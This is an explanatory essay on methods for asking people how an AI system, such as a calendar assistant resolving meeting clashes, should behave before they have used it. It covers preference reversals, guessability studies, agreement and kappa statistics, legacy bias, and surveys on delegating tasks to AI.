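# Asking people how an AI system should behave before they have seen what it can do

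## Asking what people want before they have seen the system

Elicitation without demonstration means asking people what an AI system should do before they have seen what it can do. Researchers and developers do this with surveys, written scenarios, invented transcripts and mock-ups. They use the answers to write rules for a system, to train it, or to decide whether to build it.

The running example is a calendar assistant that can read and edit a person's diary. It finds two meetings in the same hour, a weekly project call and a talk with a supplier. It could stay silent, notify the user, ask which meeting to move, propose a new time for approval, or move one meeting and report the change. Asking people which of these they would want doesn't require a working assistant.

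The five options combine two separate questions in what looks like a single scale of increasing initiative. One is whether an agent should contact the user unprompted, and the other is how far it may act before the user approves. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for how well personal agents retain their users' preferences, keeps the two apart. None of the five options fits someone who wants the assistant to move the meeting without mentioning it.

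The answer also depends on how often the assistant picks the right meeting. Suppose that replying to a question takes the user one minute, and that apologizing and rebooking after a wrongly moved meeting takes twenty. If the assistant picks correctly in a share *p* of clashes, its mistakes take up an average of (1 − *p*) × 20 minutes per clash, so letting it act saves time only if *p* is above 0.95. That average is five minutes at *p* = 0.75 and twelve seconds at *p* = 0.99. The same person, with the same dislike of interruptions and mistakes, should therefore want an assistant to ask at 0.75 and to act at 0.99. If the question does not mention *p*, the respondent has to guess it.

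People's guesses about how well a system will work can be far off. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied an email assistant that detects meeting requests. People in pretests expected it to work about 75 percent of the time, and the researchers then deliberately set it to 50 percent. In the first study, participants tried a short demo, and some then saw a gauge showing the true figure. Those who saw the gauge still expected about 68 percent, compared with 79 percent among the rest. So stating the reliability in the question helps, but respondents do not fully adjust their expectations to match it.

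A single accuracy figure is also not enough to predict whether people will accept a system. In a second study, 325 people worked through twenty emails with one of two versions of the assistant, both of which were right half the time. One version raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight requests. People who used the version with more false alarms rated it as more accurate and were more willing to accept it than people who used the other version. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suspect that a false alarm was easier to correct than a missed request.

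The calendar calculation covers minutes but not lost trust. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, distinguish agents that prepare material, suggest an action, or carry it out without further confirmation. In their scenario study with 30 participants, trust fell sharply after a single case in which the agent took more or less initiative than the user wanted, even though the outcome was correct. The sample is small, but it is plausible that someone would resent a good decision they had not authorised.

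All this makes survey answers about autonomy hard to interpret. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) presented 45 scenarios from nine areas of life to 289 US adults. People who trusted the AI more wanted more automation, and so did people who had already used AI for the task (though people who like automation may simply have tried it sooner). In their written answers, participants leaned towards letting the AI do much of the work while a human kept approval or the final decision. For the calendar, that is roughly "propose a new time for approval". The answers alone do not show whether this is a lasting wish for control or a sensible hedge by people who do not know how well the system works.

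### Stated, revealed and experienced preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they want, whether as a rule, a ranking, a description or an instruction, such as "Never move a meeting without asking me." A revealed preference is what a person's choices between concrete options imply they want. This use of the term is looser than is common in economics because the options can be hypothetical. If the same person reads descriptions of ten scheduling clashes and picks "move it and report" in eight, those choices count as revealed preferences even though no assistant has moved a meeting.

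An experienced preference is one that a person holds after seeing or using the system, say after a month in which the assistant moved six meetings and got one wrong. It is defined by that experience, whether the person expresses it in words or through choices.

The respondent who forbids unapproved moves and then picks them eight times out of ten has made an articulation error. This is a mismatch between what a person says they want and what they choose, with the same knowledge of the system. The term leaves open whether the stated rule or the choices should be followed. An exposure effect is a change in a preference caused by seeing or using the system, so unlike an articulation error, it cannot occur before the respondent has seen or used the system.

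An articulation error is easy to confuse with an exposure effect. Suppose a team asks users for a rule in March, releases the assistant in June, and finds in July that users' choices break the rule. The rule may never have matched what they would have chosen (an articulation error), or using the assistant may have changed their minds (an exposure effect). If the team had also asked users to choose between written cases in March, it could compare those choices with the rule to find the articulation error, and with the July choices to look for an exposure effect. Better questions can reduce an articulation error, but they cannot replace experience with the assistant.

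### What the respondent sees

"Before they have seen the system" covers a range of situations. The table lists six kinds of material, from a bare rule to months of use, and what each leaves out.

| What the respondent sees | In the calendar example | Whether the system can act | How reliably | With what side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract rule | "An assistant should not change a diary without permission" | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
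| Described case | A paragraph about the project call and the supplier | Assumed by the text | Withheld, unless the text gives a figure | Only those the text mentions |
| Synthetic example of behaviour | An invented log in which the assistant moves the call and reports it | Shown once, but invented | Withheld | Only those the writer put in |
| Simulated system | A mock assistant with a hidden person doing the work | Apparent only | Withheld: the respondent sees the operator's reliability | Only those that arise in the session |
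| Real outputs | Moves that a working assistant proposed for real clashes | Shown | Partly shown, for the sampled cases | Mostly withheld, since nobody lives with the result |
| Long use | Months with the assistant in one's own diary | Shown | Shown for common cases | Shown, except for rare or hidden ones |

Only the first three rows strictly involve asking people what they want without showing them a system. Studies that use a simulated system, which researchers call Wizard of Oz studies, are a borderline case because respondents experience a machine that does not exist. The rows for real outputs and long use are included for comparison.

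Even in the lower rows, people learn less about reliability than one might expect. An assistant that picks the right meeting nine times in ten will get ten out of ten about 35 percent of the time, so a respondent who looks at ten real outputs may well conclude that it never fails. Long use can also fail to reveal rare mistakes. If a user has one clash a week and the assistant moves the wrong meeting once in two hundred times, the user has roughly a 78 percent chance of seeing no errors in fifty weeks.

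### Why withhold a demonstration

Teams often have to ask people what they want from a system before they have seen it, because it does not exist yet. A team deciding whether an assistant should ever move meetings unasked would like to know what people want before it builds the feature, but nobody can have used the feature until it is built.

In other cases the system exists but trying it is dangerous. An agent that can delete records or send money may do harm on its first mistake, and nobody should have to suffer that harm to form an opinion. Written or invented cases let people judge the behaviour without an agent carrying it out. Developers can also use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how good people will find a behaviour.

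The remaining reason is that seeing today's product would anchor people's answers. People who have just watched a clumsy assistant will probably ask for approval prompts everywhere, including in a successor that hardly needs them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who are shown no product will base their answers on one they remember, and the researcher may not know which. In 2019, nearly half of the participants in the second study by Kocielnik and colleagues already used AI-based applications several times a day. Guessability studies, which show people an effect and ask them to propose a command for it, are also affected by carry-over from older technology.

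### When there may be no preference to report

The main reason not to ask early is that people may have no settled preference. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. Theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking of the options, a principle called procedure invariance. In experiments, the ranking often changes with the way of asking.

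The standard demonstration comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the first bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The other gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price they would accept for the right to play it.

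Anyone who prefers the likely $4 ought to ask more for it. But 127 of the 173 students put the higher price on the big win in every pair where they had chosen the likely win. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices matched their choices, so they were not indifferent between the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the odds, but not far enough. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets, so they give the odds more weight.

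The effect persisted when Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino with players who staked their own money. When players chose the likely win from a pair of favourable bets, they put a higher price on the big win 81 percent of the time.

Repeating a question does not show whether the answer depends on how the question is asked. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safer of two bets all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the other bet higher, at 500, 650 and 550. The student would have seemed reliable to a researcher who used only choices or only prices, but the two methods would have led to opposite conclusions about which bet the student preferred.

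Questions about AI systems ask either for a choice, such as "Which of these two assistants would you take?", or for a number that balances one thing against another, such as "How accurate must it be before you let it move your meetings?" Psychologists call the second kind matching. Slovic describes a problem in which 67 percent of people chose the road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4 percent would have chosen it. People give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching. If that also applies to calendar assistants, and people care most about control, they will look more protective of their diaries in a choice task than in a threshold question. People also find such numbers hard to produce. *Designing interfaces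 for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of having to say that 30 days of holiday are 2.5 times as good as 28.

This does not mean that every answer is an artefact. According to Slovic, economists eventually eliminated the bet reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Long use of an assistant might provide the repetition and feedback that a one-off survey lacks, which counts in favour of demonstration. But a brief look at real output may not be enough. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined ratings of the kind developers use to train language models (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions,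 with the full output on the screen each time. Most of the closely similar pairs rated by the same person in that dataset differed by less than 15 points, but about a fifth differed by 15 or more.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, where a person answers without holding any view, from constructed preferences, which carry some information, and from genuine preferences. Genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time, stay stable across equivalent wordings, fit the person's related attitudes, and predict the person's choices. Researchers can test the first three properties using only written scenarios. They can also test whether preferences predict hypothetical choices, but not whether they predict what people do with a system they have never used.

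If respondents form part of their answer while giving it, the person who writes the questions helps shape it. Slovic cites advice to economists who ask the public to price cleaner air or protected wetlands, which is to work as architects who help people build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover an existing one. For the calendar assistant, an architect would explain the consequences of a wrong move and how often to expect one, ask about project calls and suppliers separately, and let people revise the rule after seeing what it implied for each.

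## Running a guessability study and measuring agreement

In a guessability study, the researcher shows people what should happen, asks each of them to propose a way to bring it about, and counts how many propose the same thing. Because the answer is left open, the method suits a researcher who worries that the wording of a question will shape the answer. It comes from human-computer interaction. *Maximizing the guessability of symbolic input* (Wobbrock, Aung and colleagues, 2005) used it to find strokes for letters and numbers that a newcomer could guess. *A Systematic Review of Gesture Elicitation Studies* (Villarreal-Narvaez, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2020) found at least 216 such studies on gestures alone, published by August 2019.

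### The original procedure

Most of those studies follow the template of *User-Defined Gestures for Surface Computing*, in which Wobbrock, Morris and Wilson (2009) set out to find gestures for a touch-sensitive table. They took 27 commands from existing desktop and tabletop systems, ranging from "move a little" to "undo", and used their effects as referents, the effects for which participants would propose gestures. For each one, a recorded voice named and described the command. The software then played a short animation of the effect, reset the objects and waited for the participant to propose a gesture.

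Twenty people from the general public, none of whom had used an interactive table or an iPhone, made the gesture they thought would cause the effect, once with one hand and once with two. They thought aloud and rated how well each gesture fitted and how easy it was. The table logged every touch but did not try to recognise gestures, so none could fail. Wobbrock and colleagues wanted to see what people do before they adapt to a machine's errors.

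The researchers then sorted the 1,080 gestures, except for six they discarded, into groups of equivalent ones and put the most common gesture for each command in the final set. When the same gesture is the most common for two commands, the original method assigns it to the one with more agreement and gives the other its second most common gesture. Villarreal-Narvaez and colleagues note that many later studies skip this step.

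### Adapting the method to AI behaviour

In the tabletop study, the researchers fix the effect and participants supply the command. To study AI behaviour, the researcher instead has to show participants a situation and ask what the system should do. For the calendar assistant, participants might see a diary page with the project call and the supplier talk both at ten o'clock, and the question "What should the assistant do, if anything?" The question needs "if anything" because staying silent is one of the possible answers.

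The referents are now situations, and they should differ in whatever might change the answer: who is in the meeting, how soon it starts, and how hard it would be to undo a move. The published gesture studies used about 20 referents on average, which is a reasonable number of clashes to show one person. Each description should also include how reliable the assistant is. Proposals still count if the engineers could not build them, for the same reason that the table accepted every gesture.

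Choosing the winning proposal changes more. "Ask me first" can be the right action in every clash, so there are no conflicts between referents to resolve, as there would be if the same swipe won for both "copy" and "delete". But an assistant cannot both leave a meeting alone and move it, whereas a designer can let two gestures trigger one command. People who proposed a less popular gesture may therefore still get to use it, while those who proposed a less popular action get an assistant that does what other people chose, unless the developer adds a setting.

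### Two measures of agreement

Suppose 20 people see the clash. Ten want the assistant to ask which meeting to move, six want it to propose a new time for approval, and four want it to move one meeting and report the change. The agreement score from 2005 is the sum of the squared shares of the groups:

*A* = (10/20)² + (6/20)² + (4/20)² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38

Vatavu and Wobbrock (2015), in *Formalizing Agreement Analysis for Elicitation Studies*, recommended a different measure, which they took from an earlier study of touch-screen keyboards. Their agreement rate is the share of all pairs of participants who made the same proposal. A group of *k* people contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so the three groups contain 45, 15 and 6 pairs, and 20 people form 190 pairs in all:

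*AR* = (45 + 15 + 6)/190 = 66/190 = 0.347

The score is higher because it counts each person as agreeing with themselves. If 20 people made 20 different proposals, the score would be 0.05, and with 40 people and 40 proposals it would be 0.025, but the rate would be zero in both cases. For *n* participants, *AR* = (*nA* − 1)/(*n* − 1), so the two measures always rank the situations in a study in the same order. If 40 people split in the same proportions as the 20 above, the score would stay at 0.38 and the rate would rise to 0.364. About half of the gesture studies in the 2020 review reported the rate and a third reported the score, so anyone comparing a new result with an old one needs to know which measure each uses.

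Both numbers depend heavily on how the researcher groups the answers. The first three rows of the table use the same 20 answers.

| Groups | Largest group | Score | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 10, propose 6, move and report 4 | Ask (50%) | 0.380 | 0.347 |
| "Ask" and "propose" merged into "get my approval": 16 and 4 | Get my approval (80%) | 0.680 | 0.663 |
| "Ask" split into "ask at once" and "ask in the evening": 5, 5, 6 and 4 | Propose (30%) | 0.255 | 0.216 |
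| Different answers: 12 people agree, and 8 each want something else | The shared answer (60%) | 0.380 | 0.347 |

Merging two groups nearly doubles the agreement rate. Splitting one changes the winner from "ask" to "propose". The first and last rows have the same score and rate, although only the last has an answer with a majority. A report of such a study should therefore give the size of each group.

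Vatavu objected in 2019 that the choice of grouping criteria can make the size of an agreement score irrelevant. *Clarifying Agreement Calculations and Analysis for End-User Elicitation Studies* (Vatavu and Wobbrock, 2022) recommends letting a computer judge similarity where possible, which is easier with recorded hand movements than with sentences about what an assistant should do. For sentences, it is probably safest to write the grouping rules before reading the answers, have two people apply them separately, and report the result under a coarser and a finer grouping.

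Sample size is another weak point. Twenty participants is the most common choice, used in 36 percent of the reviewed studies, and Villarreal-Narvaez and colleagues suspect researchers copied it from the tabletop study. With 20 people, if the winning action gets half the votes, the 95 percent confidence interval for its share is roughly 30 to 70 percent. A sample that small may be enough to find out which actions people think of, but it's weak evidence for setting everyone's default.

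### Agreement by chance

Vatavu and Wobbrock's 2015 guidelines classify a rate between 0.3 and 0.5 as high for a study of 20 people. The calendar clash would count as high, even though half the participants want something other than the winning action. In *Fallacies of Agreement*, Tsandilas (2018) argued that these guidelines rest on problematic assumptions, that the raw rate does not correct for chance agreement, and that the usual significance tests are unreliable.

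Chance agreement arises when some answers are popular whatever the question. Two people with no view about any particular clash, who both write "ask me" every time, agree on everything. Tsandilas proposed correcting for this with kappa, a family of statistics that researchers commonly use to check whether independent raters classify things alike:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

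One common version, Fleiss' kappa, estimates chance agreement from how often each answer appears across the whole study. Suppose that 45 percent of answers across all the clashes are "ask", 25 percent "propose a time", 15 percent "notify me", 10 percent "move and report" and 5 percent "stay silent". Two answers drawn at random would then match with probability 0.45² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.30. The corrected agreement for the project call and the supplier talk is (0.347 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.07. The participants agreed on this clash only slightly more than if they had ignored its details.

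Tsandilas showed the problem by simulating participants who drew proposals at random from a skewed distribution. Their average agreement rate was 0.190, but kappa was about zero. Real data can show a milder version of the problem. In one experiment, 20 people proposed keyboard shortcuts for 42 commands, on a keyboard whose keys could also be pulled, twisted or pushed sideways. In a reanalysis hosted by LRI, a computer science laboratory at University Paris-Sud, raw agreement on what to do with the key was 0.336, chance agreement was 0.126, and kappa was 0.240. An ordinary key press made up 28 percent of all proposals, probably because people fell back on it when they could not think of anything better. In a study of AI behaviour, people could easily fall back on "Ask me first" in the same way.

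But kappa can be low even when nearly everyone shares a preference. Suppose that in every clash 19 of 20 people want to be asked and one wants the meeting moved. The agreement rate is 0.90, chance agreement is 0.905, and kappa is slightly below zero because the preference is the same in every clash. A developer choosing one default for all clashes mostly needs the agreement rate, which measures how widely people share an answer. A developer deciding whether the assistant should treat suppliers differently from colleagues needs kappa, which measures whether the situation made a difference to the answer.

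In their 2022 reply, Vatavu and Wobbrock reject the correction altogether. They argue that chance agreement is a problem when raters sort items into categories fixed in advance, but not in elicitation studies, where participants make up their own proposals. They also argue that chance produces agreement and disagreement in proportion, so correcting for only one would be a mistake.

The first argument is somewhat persuasive when people write their own answers, but much less so when they choose from a menu, such as the five options for the calendar assistant, because the categories are then fixed and a respondent without a view can still tick one. Despite the second argument, a popular fallback answer can still look like a considered response to the situation. It seems best to report the raw rate, kappa over the whole study, and how often each answer appeared. Kappa for a single situation is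 imprecise with so few people, so the 0.07 above illustrates the calculation and would not support a finding by itself.

The two sides are closer on significance tests. A team might want to know whether people agree more about clashes with outsiders than about internal ones, or whether managers agree more than their staff. Tsandilas found that the tests then used for such comparisons could have a false positive rate above 40 percent, when the nominal rate was 5 percent. For example, Vatavu and Wobbrock reported in 2016 that women and men differed in their agreement on seven of the keyboard experiment's commands, but the LRI reanalysis attributes those differences to the test's high error rate. It also discourages unplanned comparisons between groups this small (11 women and 9 men).

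Vatavu and Wobbrock later simulated 16 tests and recommended the percentile bootstrap for comparing situations within one group of people and for comparing separate groups. This method redraws the participants at random many times, recalculates the difference each time, and takes the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results. The LRI reanalysis also uses it to test for an overall difference between women and men, and finds no evidence of one.

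### Habits from older technology

Popular answers often come from the technology people already know, an effect researchers call legacy bias. Wobbrock and colleagues showed nothing specific to Windows or the Macintosh on their table and recruited people who had never used a touch screen, but still found that desktop habits strongly influenced the gestures. In a later study of web browsing by voice and gesture, some people proposed saying "F5" to refresh a page.

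Expertise can make legacy bias worse. *The Cost of Production in Elicitation Studies and the Legacy Bias-Consensus Trade off* (Williams, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of mid-air gestures for controlling anaesthesia machines. Experienced anaesthetists mimed turning knobs and flipping switches, while medical students, who knew the machines less well, came up with more novel gestures. With calendar assistants, long-time users of calendar software may ask for a pop-up with two buttons when there is a scheduling clash, while people who have had a human secretary may expect the assistant to resolve the clash before they hear of it.

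Legacy bias can be useful because people don't have to learn a gesture they already know. The benefit is less clear for AI behaviour, since a capable assistant may not need the confirmation boxes that people are used to. Familiar actions are still easier to understand, so the researcher should find out how much of the agreement comes from habit before deciding whether to reduce the bias.

Morris, Danielescu and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Legacy Bias in Gesture Elicitation Studies*, suggested three remedies:

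- Production: each person makes several proposals for the same referent, in the hope that the habitual one comes out first and fresher ones follow. A participant in the calendar study might have to give three different things the assistant could do.
- Priming: the researcher puts people in a suitable frame of mind beforehand. In gesture studies this has included jumping jacks. For the calendar, participants could first read about what the assistant can do, though a description that dwells on its competence may simply replace one bias with another.
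- Partners: people work out proposals in pairs or small groups. Twenty people in pairs then give ten proposals instead of 20, and the agreement rate rests on 45 comparisons instead of 190.

Williams and colleagues tested production against a control group. They put 54 people in a virtual-reality city street and read out 17 commands for moving, turning and selecting things. Half of the participants, the control group, made one gesture per command, and the production group made three, so each round produced 459 proposals. Expert raters classed a gesture, such as a swipe or a tap, as legacy if people would know it from a common device. Legacy gestures made up 29 percent of proposals in the control group, and 23, 25 and 21 percent in the first, second and third rounds of the production group. The drop was small and uneven across rounds.

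Most of the improvement came from the three commands for selecting buttons, where nearly everyone in the control group pointed and tapped. In the raw counts, legacy gestures for these commands fell from 71 of 81 proposals in the control group (88 percent) to 43 of 81 in the third round (53 percent). Williams and colleagues report a smaller fall, from 46.71 to 34.78 percent, but those figures appear to come from an error in the regression, which seems to have used the total number of proposals as the number of non-legacy ones. For the other 14 commands, legacy gestures fell only slightly, from 62 to 52 of 378 proposals.

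Production also reduced consensus. By the third round, the agreement rate was lower for all but two commands. For the selection commands, agreement fell because fewer people made the legacy gesture they had agreed on, and their new proposals varied. Williams and colleagues also think the new gestures may have suited the task less well, since tapping works well for picking a button in virtual reality. Even the production group's first proposals differed from the control group's, so a researcher cannot treat the first of three answers as what the person would have said if asked for only one.

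There is even less evidence for the other remedies. Williams and colleagues cite a test with 30 people in which production had little practical effect and physical warm-up exercises had a small one. For a calendar study, production is probably most useful for finding actions nobody on the team had thought of. The researcher can then ask each person which of their three proposals they would want, and calculate agreement using only those answers.

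### How the situation appears

The way a study presents its referents can also give participants the answer. *The Impacts of Referent Display on Gesture and Speech Elicitation* (Williams and Ortega, 2022) compared two augmented reality experiments. In each, 24 people proposed gestures and spoken commands for manipulating a cube. Participants in one experiment read the command's name and heard it read aloud, while those in the other watched an animation of its effect.

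Participants who had read the command repeated it word for word in 69 percent of their spoken proposals on average. For a typical command, 75 percent of them made the same spoken proposal, compared with 33 percent of those who had watched the animation. Much of the apparent consensus in the text version came from people repeating the wording they had been given, such as "create" and "delete". After the animations, the most common proposals were "appear" and "disappear".

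Gestures changed less. The agreement rates with text and with animation differed by less than 0.1 for ten of the 17 commands. The big exception was "select", where the rate was 0.84 with text and 0.09 with animation. The animation showed the cube gradually becoming brighter, and people apparently did not realise that this meant selection. So animation avoids echoed words, but participants may misunderstand it.

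The comparison has a weakness because these were separate experiments, and participants believed different things about the system. People in the text version thought they were controlling it, while people in the animated version had to guess which command someone in another room had used. But participants repeated the text so extensively that these differences are unlikely to explain all of the repetition.

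Questions about AI behaviour are more prone to this effect than questions about gestures, because people usually answer them in words. "The assistant finds a conflict that needs resolving" prompts the answer "resolve it", and "the assistant notices a clash and wonders what to do" prompts "ask me". A picture of the two overlapping meetings avoids this because it has no verb to copy. Participants should first explain in their own words what has happened, so that the researcher can catch misreadings like the one with the brightening cube. The team could also show half of the participants a picture and half a short text, and drop any winner that appears in only one group.

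### Shared expectations and satisfaction

With gestures, agreement is useful in itself, because if most people propose the same swipe for "next", a newcomer will probably try it and find that it works. There is also some evidence that people like what others agree on. In *Understanding Users' Preferences for Surface Gestures*, Morris, Wobbrock and Wilson (2010) had 22 people judge 81 gestures on an interactive table, some designed by ordinary users and some by three researchers, without telling them who had designed which. Participants preferred gestures that larger groups had proposed.

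However, a second study may produce a different winning proposal. *Four Replications of a User-Defined Gesture Study with Smart Rings* (Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) reports four repetitions of the same study by different teams, with 30 new participants each. Average agreement rates were fairly close, between 0.17 and 0.27, but the winning gestures only partly overlapped. To play music, one group drew the letter M in the air, another drew a V, the third swiped up and the fourth drew a triangle. Participants in every group rated their own gestures above 7 out of 10 on average, so people's satisfaction with their own proposals is weak evidence of which one others would like.

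Users don't have to guess an assistant's behaviour to use it, as they do with a gesture. They do have to live with the consequences, which depend on facts that the participants may all have wrong. Suppose all 20 participants assume that the assistant picks the right meeting three times in four, when it is actually right 99 times in 100. If each question takes a minute of the user's time and each mistake takes twenty, they would all want to be asked, and the agreement rate would be 1, even though letting the assistant act would save each of them time. Surveying 2,000 people with the same mistaken belief would produce the same result.

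## Asking people to describe the AI behaviour they want

Telling everyone to assume that a system works perfectly could stop them from guessing how reliable it is. In *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants*, Völkel, Buschek and colleagues (2021) asked 205 native speakers of British English to imagine living in a smart home with a voice assistant that had no technical limitations. Participants then wrote both sides of the conversations they would like to have with it.

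A written dialogue can show more of what someone wants than a single proposal can. Suppose someone has the calendar assistant say, "The supplier can also do Thursday. Shall I move her?" This person wants to approve the move but doesn't mind the assistant contacting the supplier first. A tick next to "propose a new time for approval" wouldn't show that they are happy for the assistant to make contact.

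### Dialogues with a perfect assistant

Each participant received eight everyday situations in random order: finding film times, playing music while cooking, falling asleep with the lights on, playing loud music near sensitive neighbours, packing for Italy, entertaining friends who have run out of funny stories, having trouble falling asleep, and getting up for an early meeting. Participants chose a ninth situation themselves. The descriptions gave a problem but no solution, and either side could start the conversation.

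This produced 1,835 dialogues. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 27 dialogues per scenario, and four researchers then agreed on a codebook. One researcher coded the full set and discussed doubtful cases with a colleague, so the counts below depend largely on one person's interpretation.

| What the assistant does | Participants who included it at least once | Scenario where it was most common (share of dialogues) |
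|---|---|---|
| Suggests options | 87.8% | Trouble falling asleep (60.3%) |
| Thinks ahead | 83.4% | Early meeting (45.4%) |
| Knows about the surroundings | 71.2% | Film times (50.2%) |
| Knows about the user | 58.5% | Music while cooking (28.3%) |
| Recommends one option | 51.7% | Packing for Italy (25.9%) |
| Uses humour | 45.4% | Entertaining friends (44.6%) |
| Gives an opinion | 39.0% | Loud music (20.0%) |
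| Asks for feedback or confirmation | 21.5% | Loud music (10.2%) |
| Contradicts the user | 8.3% | Loud music (6.3%) |

The middle column overstates how general these wishes are, because each person had nine chances to include a behaviour. If every dialogue had an independent 18 percent chance of showing an assistant that thinks ahead, about 83 percent of people would write at least one such dialogue. Humour depended almost entirely on the scenario. Of the roughly 93 people who included it anywhere, about 91 did so when the task was to entertain friends. Even in that scenario, more than half of people wrote an assistant without humour.

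Völkel and colleagues also used "thinking ahead" more narrowly than the phrase might suggest, for an assistant that proposes a next step nobody asked for, such as booking tickets after looking up film times. The user spoke first in 91.9 percent of the dialogues people wrote, including every one about film times. The assistant spoke first most often in the loud-music scenario, at 27.3 percent, perhaps because it could know that the neighbours were getting annoyed when the user did not. A calendar clash that the user has not noticed is similar, so people might accept more unprompted contact there than the overall figure suggests.

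### What an assumption of perfection leaves out

The instruction removed technical limits, but participants still remembered existing products. Most (94.1 percent) had used a voice assistant, and 32.2 percent used one every day. When the user spoke first, 73.1 percent of dialogues opened with the assistant's name, as existing products required. Depending on the scenario, between 14 and 33 percent of dialogues were plain commands with a short reply, such as setting an alarm for eight. In an earlier study by the same team, participants filled in only the assistant's lines, and their dialogues for functional tasks closely resembled conversations with existing products.

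Some of this legacy bias probably comes from the choice of scenarios, which the researchers based on the most popular uses of Google Home and Amazon's Alexa. But in the open scenario, where people could choose anything, 53.8 percent still described an existing use, while 44.7 percent went beyond existing uses. One person wanted an assistant that would plan the week's housework and chase them up if they didn't report it done. So the instruction does lead some people to imagine new uses, but many still seem to picture a familiar product with its faults removed.

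Dialogues with a faultless assistant leave out much of what a developer needs to know. A perfect calendar assistant never moves the wrong meeting, so letting it act always saves time. The dialogues cannot show how often a real assistant should ask, how it should report a mistake, or who should apologise to the supplier.

Participants also left out other drawbacks. In a third of the dialogues, the assistant spoke first or the user spoke to it without calling it by name, which implies that it was always listening. Völkel and colleagues point out that earlier research found people uncomfortable with this. The participants in Völkel's study may not have thought about privacy, or may have assumed that a perfect assistant would be trustworthy.

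Still, about a fifth of participants had the assistant ask for feedback or confirmation even when it was perfect. Many of the offers to take a next step were also questions, such as whether to book the tickets. This is some evidence that people want to be consulted for reasons other than fear of mistakes, although they may have copied how existing assistants behave. A researcher could test this by telling half the respondents that the assistant never errs and the other half that it errs one time in twenty. The difference between the groups would show how much the risk of error matters.

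### Surveys of which tasks people would hand over

Dialogues take a long time to analyse, so researchers who want to cover many tasks usually ask for a rating instead. For *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) compiled 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to walking the dog. In one survey, people considered doing the task themselves, and in another, asking someone else to do it. Each of the 992 respondents saw one task and chose among no AI, a human leading with help from AI, an AI leading with help from a human, and full automation.

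The most common choice was a human who leads with help from AI, and no task had an average close to full automation. Scheduling an important meeting with several co-workers averaged 3 on a scale where 1 meant no AI and 4 meant full automation. At level 3, the AI does the work but asks for suggestions or confirmation "when appropriate", which doesn't tell the designer of a calendar assistant when it should ask. Reading a bedtime story to one's child averaged only 1.8. People trusted AI almost as much with the story as with the meeting, but found reading to their child far more rewarding. These averages come from about five people per task, so they are mainly illustrative.

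The larger problem is that Lubars and Tan told respondents to rely on their own beliefs about an AI agent, which could be "a computer, machine, robot, or some other form of automation". Someone who chose "no AI" may have disliked the idea of delegating the task or may have pictured a machine that would do it badly. Trust in the machine's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 in one survey and 0.59 in the other. Beliefs about capability probably explain part of this correlation, and the order of the questions may also have contributed, since respondents always rated their trust immediately before choosing how much to delegate.

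In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) measured what workers want AI to do separately from what it can do. Between January and May 2025, they asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. Workers first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job. They then answered a question that began, "If an AI can do this task for you completely", and rated how much they would want that from 1 to 5. A group of 52 AI experts rated how well existing systems could do each task. The resulting database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks.

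For 46.1 percent of the tasks, workers' average rating was above the midpoint. Combining their ratings with the experts' gives four groups:

| | Experts rate capability high | Experts rate capability low |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' desire high | 43.1% of tasks | 12.7% |
| Workers' desire low | 31.6% | 12.6% |

The top row adds up to about 56 percent, so the cut-off for "high" desire must be looser than an average above the midpoint. But the table shows why it helps to ask about desire and capability separately. For nearly a third of tasks, AI is already capable but workers don't want it used, so a better system would not solve the problem. For an eighth, workers want help that the experts thought AI could not yet give. A single question about whether AI should do the task could get a "no" in both cases. Separate ratings also let a team replace the experts' judgements from early 2025, which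 are out of date, without surveying the workers again.

The separation is not complete, because an AI that "can do" a task may still make mistakes. In recorded answers about how they imagined using AI at work, 28 percent of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings, and 45 percent of those, or about one participant in eight overall, mentioned doubts about AI's accuracy or reliability. Some of them may have kept those doubts in mind when rating their tasks.

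Workers' ratings also depended much more on the person than on the task. After adjusting for background and attitudes, Shao and colleagues attributed only about 5 percent of the remaining variance to differences between tasks. They collected at most about eight ratings per task on average. With eight ratings per task, only about 30 percent of the variance in the task averages would reflect real differences between tasks. This noise pulls correlations towards zero, so the weak correlation they found between desire and capability (0.17) is probably too low. The sizes of the four groups barely changed when they kept only 238 tasks with clearer ratings, but the position of any single task is much less certain.

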